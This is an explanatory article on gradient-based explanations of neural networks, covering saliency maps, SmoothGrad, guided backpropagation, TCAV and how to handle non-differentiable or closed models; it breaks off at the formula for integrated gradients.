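# Gradient-based explanations of neural networks, from saliency maps to concept activation vectors

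## How backpropagation turns a network's output into an explanation

Gradient-based explanations are methods for finding what a neural network's output depends on. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training tunes them on examples until the formula does something useful, such as naming the animal in a photograph. Nobody can tell from the weights alone why the network gave a particular answer. But the formula consists of simple steps with known derivatives, so a computer can calculate, for each input number, how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates. A saliency map shows them as a picture, brightest at the pixels where the rate is highest.

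Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the classifier's probability at that data point. They tested this definition on iris flowers, handwritten digits and molecules that might cause mutations, without using deep networks. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to an image network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, replaced pixels with concepts chosen by the user, such as stripes, and measured how the network's output changes as its internal activations move toward a concept. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict from named concepts, still uses gradient-based maps to find which parts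 of a bird photograph each concept's score comes from.

### The network as a function

Once training has finished, the weights stay as they are and the network is an ordinary function. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the input is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The function works in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as

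$$f(x) = W^m \phi\big(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x + b^1)\dots) + b^{m-1}\big) + b^m$$

where $W^l$ and $b^l$ hold the weights and biases of layer $l$, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. A very common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a probability, Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit, and the notation of Wang and colleagues allows either.

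The choice between logit and probability matters because a class's probability can rise merely through a fall in the scores of other classes. Simonyan and colleagues ran into this problem in a related experiment, in which they altered an image step by step to raise the output for one class. Suppose that darkening one pixel lowers the logit for "dog" and leaves the logit for "cat" unchanged. The probability of "cat" goes up, and its gradient marks the pixel as relevant, although the cat score does not depend on that pixel. This may suit someone who wants to know why the classifier answered "cat" rather than "dog", but they should know that the gradient also reflects changes in the dog score. Kim and colleagues describe the logit as the usual starting point for saliency maps.

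### One algorithm, two uses

The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of a function that consists of several steps. If $f$ depends on intermediate quantities $x_1, \dots, x_D$, and these depend on an earlier quantity $u_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\,\frac{\partial x_d}{\partial u_i}.$$

The sum is there because $u_i$ has an effect through each of the quantities computed directly from it, as the University of Edinburgh's *Backpropagation of Derivatives* explains. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the gradient of a whole network's output with respect to an input as a sum over every path between the two. Each path contributes the product of the weights and the derivatives of the non-linear functions along it.

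A deep network has too many paths from input to output to list. Backpropagation avoids listing them by starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time, storing for each activation the total rate at which the output changes with it. When several paths end with the same steps, the algorithm computes the shared part only once. At a weighted sum, it multiplies this rate by the weight. At a ReLU, it multiplies by one if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass and by zero if it was negative, so the ReLU either passes the gradient back unchanged or blocks it.

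One backward pass yields the derivative for every input number. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), this takes less than six times as long as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as long, however many inputs there are. Estimating the derivatives by nudging each of the photograph's 150,528 numbers in turn would take 150,528 extra evaluations. Backpropagation does need extra memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass.

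Backpropagation is best known as a way to train networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented it in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) as a learning procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the actual and the desired output. Training differentiates the loss, a measure of that gap, with respect to the weights. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out, explanation instead differentiates a chosen output with respect to the inputs. The weights stay fixed, and the calculation doesn't require the correct answer.

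Training uses the rate of change with respect to the weights, while explanation uses the rate with respect to the input. For a single term $w \cdot x$ with $w = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, the first rate is 1, the value of $x$, and the second is 0.5, the value of $w$. The backward pass goes through every layer on its way to the input, so it also produces the rates for the activations without extra computation.

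### Both passes by hand

The whole calculation fits on paper for a toy function with two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

The part with $x_1$ is an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017); the term $0.5\,x_2$ is added here so that two features can be compared. We can treat $f$ as a logit and $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the brightness of two pixels. The output rises one for one with $x_1$ until $x_1$ reaches 1, after which increasing $x_1$ has no effect. The second pixel always contributes half its value.

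The ReLU's input is $z = 1 - x_1$, and its activation is $h = \text{ReLU}(z)$. For each of two points, the table shows the forward pass to the output and then the backward pass to the inputs.

| Quantity | At (0.5, 1) | At (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $z = 1 - x_1$ | 0.5 | −1 |
| $h = \text{ReLU}(z)$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $f = 1 - h + 0.5\,x_2$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| $\partial f/\partial h$ | −1 | −1 |
| $\partial h/\partial z$ (the gate) | 1 | 0 |
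| $\partial z/\partial x_1$ | −1 | −1 |
| $\partial f/\partial x_1$ (product of the three rates above) | 1 | 0 |
| $\partial f/\partial x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At (0.5, 1) the gradient is (1, 0.5). Raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the output from 1 to 1.1, which matches the gradient. At (2, 1) the gate is shut and the gradient is (0, 0.5). The derivative of the output with respect to the activation $h$, however, is −1 at both points. Raising $h$ above zero at (2, 1) would lower the output, but no small change in $x_1$ can raise $h$ there. The derivative with respect to an activation can therefore be nonzero even when the derivative with respect to an input is zero.

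### What a gradient licenses

A gradient describes how a network's output responds to small changes near one input. Simonyan and colleagues justify their maps with a first-order Taylor expansion, in which the class score close to a given image is approximately a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient as its coefficients. The sign of each entry shows whether the prediction would rise or fall if that feature increased slightly, and its size shows how strong the effect would be. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for small enough changes, the gradient always correctly shows whether a model's output is sensitive to a feature.

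The gradient may predict the change in output only for very small changes in input. At (0.5, 1) the toy function has a rate of 1 for $x_1$, so raising $x_1$ by 1 should add 1 to the output. It adds only 0.5, because the function goes flat halfway. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, varying one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. They checked whether an explanation could predict if the output would rise, or if it would vary much at all. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient could do better than two more elaborate methods. On images, every method they tried, including the gradient, was about as good as guessing, and windows from 1 to 50 per cent gave similar results. The image test was hard because each feature was a single pixel, while people read saliency maps by region, but the results are still a reason not to rely on a bright pixel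 to predict how the output will change.

A feature's gradient can differ from its contribution to the output. The toy function gives 0 at (0, 0) and 1.5 at (2, 1), with $x_1$ contributing 1 and $x_2$ contributing 0.5, yet the gradient with respect to $x_1$ at (2, 1) is 0. This problem is called saturation. Integrated gradients is meant to correct it by averaging gradients along a path from a reference input.

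Sensitivity and contribution can also differ where the function is not flat. Ancona and colleagues take a linear model of the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with $100,000 in $x_1$ and $1,000 in $x_2$. The gradient is almost ten times larger for $x_2$, so an investor should put an extra dollar there, but $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from $x_1$. For an image of a car, the gradient shows what would make it more or less a car, while most people, as *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes, want to know what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a partly hidden rooster. Pixels that cover the bird can get high sensitivity because changing them in the right way would reveal more of the rooster, although they did not contribute to the classification "rooster".

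A feature's contribution is hard to define when features interact. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) uses the function $f = x_1 x_2$ to argue that gradients get influence wrong. With $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1{,}000$, the gradient is 1,000 with respect to $x_1$ and only 5 with respect to $x_2$, but the paper holds that the larger input, $x_2$, contributed more. However, setting either input to zero makes the product zero, so any division of the 5,000 between them rests on a convention. The gradient has a definite meaning, the rate at which the output changes with each input, even if that is not what the user wanted to know.

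A gradient also carries no information about causes in the world. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that if cars in the training photographs usually stand on highways, nothing in ordinary training stops a classifier from using the highway to recognise the car. High gradients on the road surface would then correctly describe the classifier. Baehrens and colleagues make the same point with outliers. One stray training example can distort the model nearby, and the gradients change with it because they explain the model whether or not it is right.

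### One input or a whole class

A gradient is specific to the input at which it is computed. The toy function has the gradient (1, 0.5) at one point and (0, 0.5) at another, so neither gradient explains the whole function. Baehrens and colleagues saw this specificity as the main advantage of gradient explanations. In their iris experiment, the classifier separated versicolor from a class that combined setosa and virginica. The explanations for setosa flowers pointed to petals smaller than versicolor's, and those for virginica pointed to larger ones. Averaging the explanations over the combined class would tend to cancel the two effects and make petal size look less important than it is.

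Saliency maps explain one image at a time, which is a drawback when someone wants to know about a whole class. Kim and colleagues imagine maps for two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one of them. To judge how important ears are to the prediction "cat", a person would have to go through the maps picture by picture and form an impression. Simonyan and colleagues had a class-wide method, which starts from a blank image, holds the weights fixed, and follows the gradient until the image scores highly for the class. The result shows what raises the score in general but doesn't explain any particular photograph. Kim and colleagues instead compute a rate for every image in the class and report the share that is positive, an approach they call TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The share can hide a split like the one among the irises, because a class with half its rates positive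 and half negative gets the same score whether the effects are strong or negligible.

Most authors call an explanation of one input "local" and an explanation of a class or a whole model "global". Ancona and colleagues instead use both terms for explanations of a single input, with "local" meaning sensitivity to tiny changes and "global" meaning contribution relative to a reference input.

### Where and what

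A map over pixels shows only locations, which is often too little even when the map is accurate. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a bird classifier whose heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. The maps are almost identical, and a viewer cannot tell whether colour, texture or the shape of a body part determined the classification. *CRAFT* (2022) calls the two halves of the problem "where" and "what". *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that people may guess the "what" and form a mistaken idea of what the model uses.

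In Kim and colleagues' method, the user chooses a concept in advance and supplies example images of it. A simple classifier finds a direction in one layer's activations that separates these images from others, and backpropagation gives the rate at which the logit changes along that direction. The result for each image is a single number for a named concept, such as "striped", with no location. In *CBM-Bench*, the network already has a score for each named concept, and the maps use the gradient of that score to show where in the image it comes from. Both kinds of explanation are limited to concepts that somebody thought to include.

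## Checking whether a model can be explained with gradients

Gradient-based explanations differentiate the finished function, so they also work on models that weren't trained by gradient descent. The model's output must vary smoothly enough with its inputs or activations, and the user needs either the weights or a service that runs the backward pass and returns the gradients. The Alan Turing Institute's *Gradient Based*, a catalogue page for seven explanation techniques, lists requirements such as "differentiable", "gradient access" and "white box" (the user can see inside the model).

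A model can have corners and still be smooth enough for gradient-based explanations. A ReLU, for example, has no derivative where its input is exactly zero, so software uses a fixed value there, usually zero. This does little harm because a ReLU network has a derivative almost everywhere. A step function also has a derivative almost everywhere, but that derivative is zero, so the backward pass runs without an error and returns only zeros.

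A network trained by gradient descent can nearly always be explained with gradients. Training requires useful gradients with respect to the weights, and in a product $w \cdot x$, a network that can pass back a gradient for $w$ can normally pass one back for $x$ too. However, some networks trained this way lack useful gradients with respect to their inputs, and some networks trained by other methods have them.

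### Smooth models trained without gradients

Evolution strategies train a network by repeatedly adding random noise to its weights, scoring each altered copy, and shifting the weights towards the copies that did best. This takes only forward passes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a version for networks with billions of parameters, and according to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) the approach can compete with reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models. Fine-tuning a language model this way changes its weights but not its formula, so backpropagation can still explain it. But evolution strategies can also train a network full of step functions, so one has to check the architecture rather than the training method.

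Kernel ridge regression doesn't need repeated adjustments at all. It predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples, and fitting it means solving one system of linear equations:

$$\hat f(x) = K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}y$$

Here $K(x,X)$ contains the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs $X$, $y$ contains the training answers, and $\lambda$ limits overfitting. If the similarity measure is smooth, so is $\hat f$. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) fits such a model and uses its input gradients to find the input directions that matter.

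In their experiment on mutations, Baehrens and colleagues explained a Gaussian process classifier, which also predicts from similarities to training examples. Its inputs were counts of 142 molecular substructures. These counts are whole numbers, but the classifier's formula also accepts fractions, so the gradient exists. Of ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations, nine had positive gradients, and all five known to suppress the effect had negative ones.

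### Gradient-trained models without a useful gradient

Binarised networks save memory and power by restricting activations, and usually weights too, to two values. A typical unit outputs $t = 1$ if its input $z$ is above zero and $t = 0$ otherwise. Spiking networks, which imitate nerve cells, have a similar jump, because a unit fires once its voltage reaches a threshold. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) explains that the derivative of such a step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is not well defined. If every path from input to output passes through a step, the whole network's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

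Engineers still train these networks by gradient descent, keeping the step in the forward pass but using a different derivative in the backward pass. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses a common substitute called the straight-through estimator, which treats the step as if its slope were 1 for any $z$ from −1 to 1 and 0 elsewhere. For example, the unit outputs 1 at both $z = 0.3$ and $z = 0.4$, so the true slope there is 0, but the backward pass uses 1.

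It is doubtful whether a map built from such substitutes explains anything. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, found a good justification for using them in a single unit that fires at random, with a probability that depends on its voltage. If the substitute matches that probability curve, it is the exact derivative of the unit's average output. But in general, the substitutes are not the gradient of any substitute loss, so a map made from them lacks the definite meaning of a true gradient.

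Widdicombe and Julier (2021), in *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks*, compared maps from five binarised and five ordinary image classifiers. The plain gradient maps looked alike. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, gave worse results for the binarised networks at 20 per cent noise, as these networks needed only about 2 to 6 per cent. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer, often highlighted the background and once returned a blank map. It consistently highlighted the object for only one of the five binarised networks. Widdicombe and Julier compared the maps by eye, and a map that highlights the object can look right even if it doesn't match the network's computation. The resemblance between the plain maps is therefore weak evidence that the substitute gradients explain the model. *Visual Explanations from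 Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals* (2021) avoids the need for a substitute by using the time between spikes instead of a gradient.

A quick test for substitute gradients is to change a few inputs very slightly and compare the actual change in the output with the change that the gradient predicts. The two agree in a smooth network, but in a binarised one the output often does not change even though the software returns a nonzero gradient. Rounding only the weights, a common way to fit a large model on a small machine, does not cause this problem, because the output still varies continuously with the input.

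### A tree with one split

A decision tree compares features with thresholds and outputs a constant for each combination of results. If a tree outputs 1 when income exceeds 50 and 0 otherwise, its gradient for an applicant with an income of 60 is 0, although income is the only feature the tree uses. Random forests and gradient-boosted ensembles combine many trees, so their output is also constant between thresholds.

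A finite difference seems to offer a way out: lower the income by a step $h$ and divide the change in output by $h$.

| Step $h$ | Output at 60 | Output at $60-h$ | Change | Change divided by $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/15 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/30 |

The quotient is zero for any step below 10, and from 10 upwards it shrinks as the step grows, so it depends on the step as much as on the tree. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend reporting the change in output without dividing it by the step. For example, "lowering income by 15 changes the output from 1 to 0" is exactly true. The right step depends on the question, and one standard deviation of the feature is a possible default.

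A large step can move the input outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a noisy square function, using points between −5 and 5. A step of 1 moved every point above 4 outside that range, and the differences in prediction there were too irregular to interpret.

### Tokens and hard choices

A language model receives text as tokens, each of which is a number in a vocabulary, and raising that number by 0.1 makes no sense. But the model first looks up a list of real numbers for each token, called its embedding, and the steps after that are normally smooth. The usual solution is therefore to differentiate the logit with respect to each embedding and combine the derivatives into one number per token. However, the gradient describes the effect of small changes to an embedding, which produce embeddings that belong to no word. Swapping one word for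 another is a large change, and the gradient may predict its effect badly.

Some models also involve discrete choices, such as which few of many subnetworks process each token or which top-ranked documents are retrieved before answering. A gradient describes the branch that ran but can miss the effect of the inputs that determined the choice. Suppose that $f = x_1$ when $x_2 > 0$ and $f = -x_1$ otherwise. At (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), yet making $x_2$ negative would change the output from 3 to −3. A classifier's final label is also a discrete choice, which is one reason to differentiate a logit instead. For generated text, one can differentiate the log-probability of a chosen token.

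### Pipelines that mix trees and networks

Lenders sometimes combine a neural network with a tree ensemble and convert the result into a rank among applicants. Gradients are more misleading for this combination than for trees alone, where they are all zero and the failure is easy to notice. If only the trees use income, the saliency map shows sensible values for other features and zero for income, and a reader can't tell from the map that income affects the rank.

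When the score is a weighted sum, we can explain each part with its own method and add the results using the same weights. This doesn't work with the conversion into ranks, because it isn't linear. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for such cases, developed at the company ZestFinance. On the income tree, integrated gradients adds up only zero gradients along the line from a baseline (the reference input) of 40 to an input of 60, although the output rises by 1. The generalized version integrates over the smooth stretches and adds the jumps, crediting each jump to the feature whose threshold the line crosses, so income gets the full 1.

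The method needs every threshold in every tree, and each threshold must apply to a single feature. A binarised network doesn't qualify, because it applies its thresholds to weighted sums of many features. Merrill and colleagues proved that theirs is the only method that satisfies their axioms, which is decisive only for someone who accepts them. In a test on artificial data, a feature of pure noise received no attribution and a copy of the correct answer received all of it. In another artificial test, with two overlapping ovals, the attributions matched the regions more closely than those of TreeExplainer, an established method for trees. The developers' tests are sensible, but they don't show how well the method explains a working credit model.

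### Closed models

Many companies offer a model only through an interface that takes an input and returns an output. Without the weights, a user can still estimate a gradient from queries by adding random noise to the input and giving more weight to noise that comes with high outputs. With normally distributed noise $\epsilon_i$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+\epsilon_i)\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\sigma^2}$$

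This approximates the slope of a blurred version of $f$, so it can be nonzero even for a tree. At an income of 60, with enough queries, it gives about 0.024 for $\sigma = 10$ and practically zero for $\sigma = 1$, so the user again has to choose a distance.

Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, introduced GEEX, a method that combines such estimates along a path from a baseline, as integrated gradients does. Each explanation took 5,000 queries. To test the explanations, they deleted pixels in order of attribution and gave higher scores for larger falls in the classifier's confidence. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, GEEX scored 0.947 and integrated gradients, with full access to the model, scored 0.943. On photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, GEEX fell behind, with 0.795 against 0.881, because its estimates get noisier as the number of pixels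 grows. The estimated gradient without the path scored 0.381 on the photographs, slightly worse than deleting pixels at random.

For the photographs, Cai and Wunder also smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together, which makes the maps more usable but somewhat less correct. RISE, which only masks random parts of the image and records the output, scored 0.766 with the same number of queries, so GEEX improved only modestly on simple masking. GEEX also needs an interface that accepts slightly altered numbers as input and returns a score, so it can't be applied directly to a chatbot that takes and returns only text.

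### A differentiable stand-in

Another option is to train a smooth model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original, and then differentiate the surrogate. Baehrens and colleagues did this for the digit classifier, a support vector machine that gave no probabilities. Their surrogate estimated the probability of each class from the labels that the original classifier had assigned to nearby training points. It disagreed with the original on only 2 per cent of the test digits.

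Surrogates that give the same labels can have very different slopes, however. The curve $1/(1+e^{-k(x-50)})$, with outputs above 0.5 counted as 1, is a natural surrogate for the income tree and reproduces all of its labels for any positive $k$. At an income of 60, its slope is about 0.02 for $k = 0.1$ but about 0.00005 for $k = 1$, more than 400 times smaller. Engineers also often use surrogates to replace slow simulations, and Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that surrogates add further uncertainty and assumptions. An explanation of a surrogate should include a measure of how well the surrogate imitates the original model near the input being explained.

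### Finite steps along a concept vector

In TCAV, the direction that stands for a concept is its concept activation vector (CAV). Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, write the concept sensitivity of an input $x$ as

$$S(x) = \nabla g\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where $h$ is the part of the model up to the chosen layer, $g$ is the part from there to the logit, and $v$ is the CAV. Only $g$ has to be differentiable, so a token lookup or a hard choice in $h$ does no harm.

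If $g$ has no usable gradient, for instance because a forest classifies the activations of a network, one can move the activations a distance $s$ along the vector $v$ and record $g(h(x)+s\,v)-g(h(x))$. This needs no gradient, but the user must be able to read and change the activations, which rules out most closed models. The result depends on $s$, as in the income example. A long step can also produce activations that no real input would cause, and nearly any step does so in a binarised layer.

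### When to do without gradients

For a model that consists only of trees, TreeSHAP is usually the better choice. It computes Shapley values, which measure how much adding a feature changes the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Computing them directly takes exponentially many evaluations, but TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to do it efficiently. In the income example, if half the applicants in the reference data earn more than 50, the average output is 0.5, and an income of 60 is credited with the remaining 0.5. If they all earn more than 50, it is credited with nothing. The user chooses the reference data instead of a step. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that there is also a choice between filling in missing features independently of the known ones and filling them in to fit. The two methods give the same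 answer only when the features are independent.

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes. For text, the user can delete a word instead. The method works on spiking networks, models that make discrete choices, and closed models. Covering a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with separate patches of 16 by 16 takes 196 queries, far fewer than the 5,000 for GEEX, but the map is coarser and depends on the patch size and on what replaces the covered pixels. Occlusion is a good choice for asking what would happen if a region or word were absent, even when the model has good gradients. For questions about small changes to thousands of separate inputs, backpropagation takes much less computation if the model is smooth and open.

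## Computing a saliency map for an input

Computing a saliency map takes one forward pass, one or more backward passes, and several decisions about how to turn derivatives into a picture. These decisions can change the picture considerably, so anyone publishing a map should report them.

### From photograph to map

Backpropagation starts from a single number, so the user first chooses which output to explain. For a classifier this is usually the logit of the predicted class, but the logit of any class can be used. If a photograph shows a monkey and a spoon, the map for each class should concentrate on the matching object. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) used this expectation to compare several kinds of map. The difference between two logits is also a single number, and its gradient shows which pixels most affect the score of one class relative to the other.

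The forward pass must treat the image exactly as training did, including any resizing and any subtraction of an average colour. Random components such as dropout, which switches off units during training, should be inactive. The backward pass then returns three derivatives for each pixel of a colour photograph, for red, green and blue, but the map has room for only one. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude:

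$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

Suppose a pixel has the derivatives 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. The maximum rule gives 0.4, which shows that the pixel's colour matters. The sum is 0, which means that brightening all the channels equally would leave the logit unchanged. If a method's values should add up to a total, only summing the channels preserves that total. The same choice arises when combining the derivatives for a token's embedding.

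The next decision is whether to keep the gradient's signs or take absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues recommend keeping the signs for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. On photographs they got clearer pictures from absolute values. A classifier may recognise a ball both when it is dark on a bright background, where the gradient on the ball is negative, and when it is bright on a dark one, where the gradient is positive. But absolute values hide whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class, so Ancona and colleagues left them out of their comparison of methods.

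The last step is to scale the values for display. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and if the largest sets the scale, the map can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. A signed map needs a colour scale with a neutral colour at zero, such as blue for negative values, grey for zero and red for positive ones. If each map is scaled to its own maximum, an image with tiny gradients everywhere produces a map as bright as an image with large ones, so two maps should use the same scale when they are compared.

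### The raw gradient and gradient times input

The raw gradient is the fastest map to compute, requiring one forward and one backward pass. To test whether it locates objects, Simonyan and colleagues entered it in a 2013 competition. They turned each map into a box around the object, using a network trained only on class labels. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images. The winning method, which was also trained on boxes, failed on 29.9 per cent. The maps therefore contain information about location, although they look grainy and match the object only roughly.

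Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, the product of a feature's gradient and its input value is exactly what the feature adds to the output, like the capital from each of the two investments in the earlier example. In other models, the products can be badly off. At (2, 1), the toy function $f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$ has the gradient (0, 0.5), so gradient times input is also (0, 0.5). It misses $x_1$ entirely because of saturation, and the attributions add up to 0.5 although the output is 1.5.

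Gradient times input can also overstate a feature's contribution. For the product $x_1x_2$ with inputs of 5 and 1,000, it assigns 5,000 to each feature, which adds up to twice the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the example of $\text{ReLU}(x-10)$, where $x$ has no effect until it passes 10. The attribution jumps from 0 at $x = 9.9$ to 10.1 at $x = 10.1$, even though the output there is only 0.1.

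Multiplying the gradient by the input makes saliency maps of photographs look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. If black pixels have the value zero, a black ball never shows up on the map, however much the classifier relies on it.

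### Averaging over noisy copies

The graininess of raw gradient maps has a likely cause in the shape of the function. Smilkov and colleagues took one photograph, moved gradually to a copy with noise too faint to see, and recorded the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every image on the way correctly. If a derivative changes so much between images that look identical, its value at any one of them says little. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

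$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

In the SmoothGrad paper's experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. Each copy requires one forward and one backward pass. The paper also applies the same averaging to other gradient methods and reports that training the network on noisy images sharpens its maps further.

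At (2, 1) with $\sigma = 1$, the noise takes $x_1$ below 1 in about 16 per cent of copies. The toy function's slope in $x_1$ is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so SmoothGrad gives $x_1$ about 0.16 and $x_2$ exactly 0.5. With 50 copies, about two runs in three give $x_1$ a value between 0.12 and 0.20. The noise level matters more than this sampling variation. The expected value for $x_1$ is 0.02 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.31 with $\sigma = 2$. SmoothGrad thus detects a saturated feature if the noise reaches past the flat region, but it measures the slope of a blurred version of the function, not how much the feature contributed. The query-based estimates for closed models approximate the same blurred slope.

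This interpretation holds only if the derivatives keep their signs when they are averaged. Sarpong and Commey, unlike the original paper, write SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, and they point out that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a derivative is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 but the average of absolute values is 1, so the fluctuation that SmoothGrad should remove stays in the map.

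Noise can also push pixels out of their valid range. A completely black pixel becomes darker than black in half of the copies, a value that never occurs in the training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining graininess to these out-of-range samples. It found this noise in almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6 per cent, and proposes adapting the sampling to reduce it.

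Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the raw gradient or integrated gradients, with the biggest improvement for objects on a uniform background. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth to compare the maps with. Smoothing makes a map easier to read, but the network may really depend on scattered pixels, and smoothing would hide that.

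VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but reports the variance of each derivative instead of its average:

$$a_i = \operatorname{Var}_{\epsilon}\!\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

For the toy function with $\sigma = 1$, VarGrad gives 0.13 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The score for $x_2$ is 0 because its gradient is constant, even though it always adds half its value to the output. A VarGrad map shows where the gradient varies, so a reader who treats it as a map of importance will overlook every feature with a constant gradient.

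### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which image patterns activate the units deep inside a network. An existing method, the deconvolutional network, gave no sharp pictures for the higher layers of their network, because it relied on max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region, and their network had none. As Simonyan and colleagues had shown, the deconvolutional network is the same as ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rules. If $z$ is the ReLU's input in the forward pass and $R$ is the gradient that arrives from above, the three methods pass back the following:

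| Method | Gradient passed below the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | $R$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |

The extra condition is meant to follow only units that push the output up. The method takes no more computation than the raw gradient, and its pictures are very clean. But the result is not the gradient of any function, which Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge by calling it "imputed".

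Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients inside the network, which can hide positive effects of the input. At (0.5, 1), the toy function's true gradient is (1, 0.5). The gradient that arrives at the ReLU is −1, because a higher activation would lower the output. Guided backpropagation discards it, which removes the first feature's positive effect and leaves a map of (0, 0.5). The method can also show an effect where there is none. The function $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ is always zero, but for positive $x$ guided backpropagation keeps the first path, drops the second and gives a gradient of 1.

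Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps in their comparison, but that it often failed on images with a uniform background and was the worst at distinguishing two objects in one image. Its maps also change little when random numbers replace the network's weights. It may still help show what a deep unit responds to, but it is a poor choice for explaining a classification.

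### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by looking at the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has moved:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

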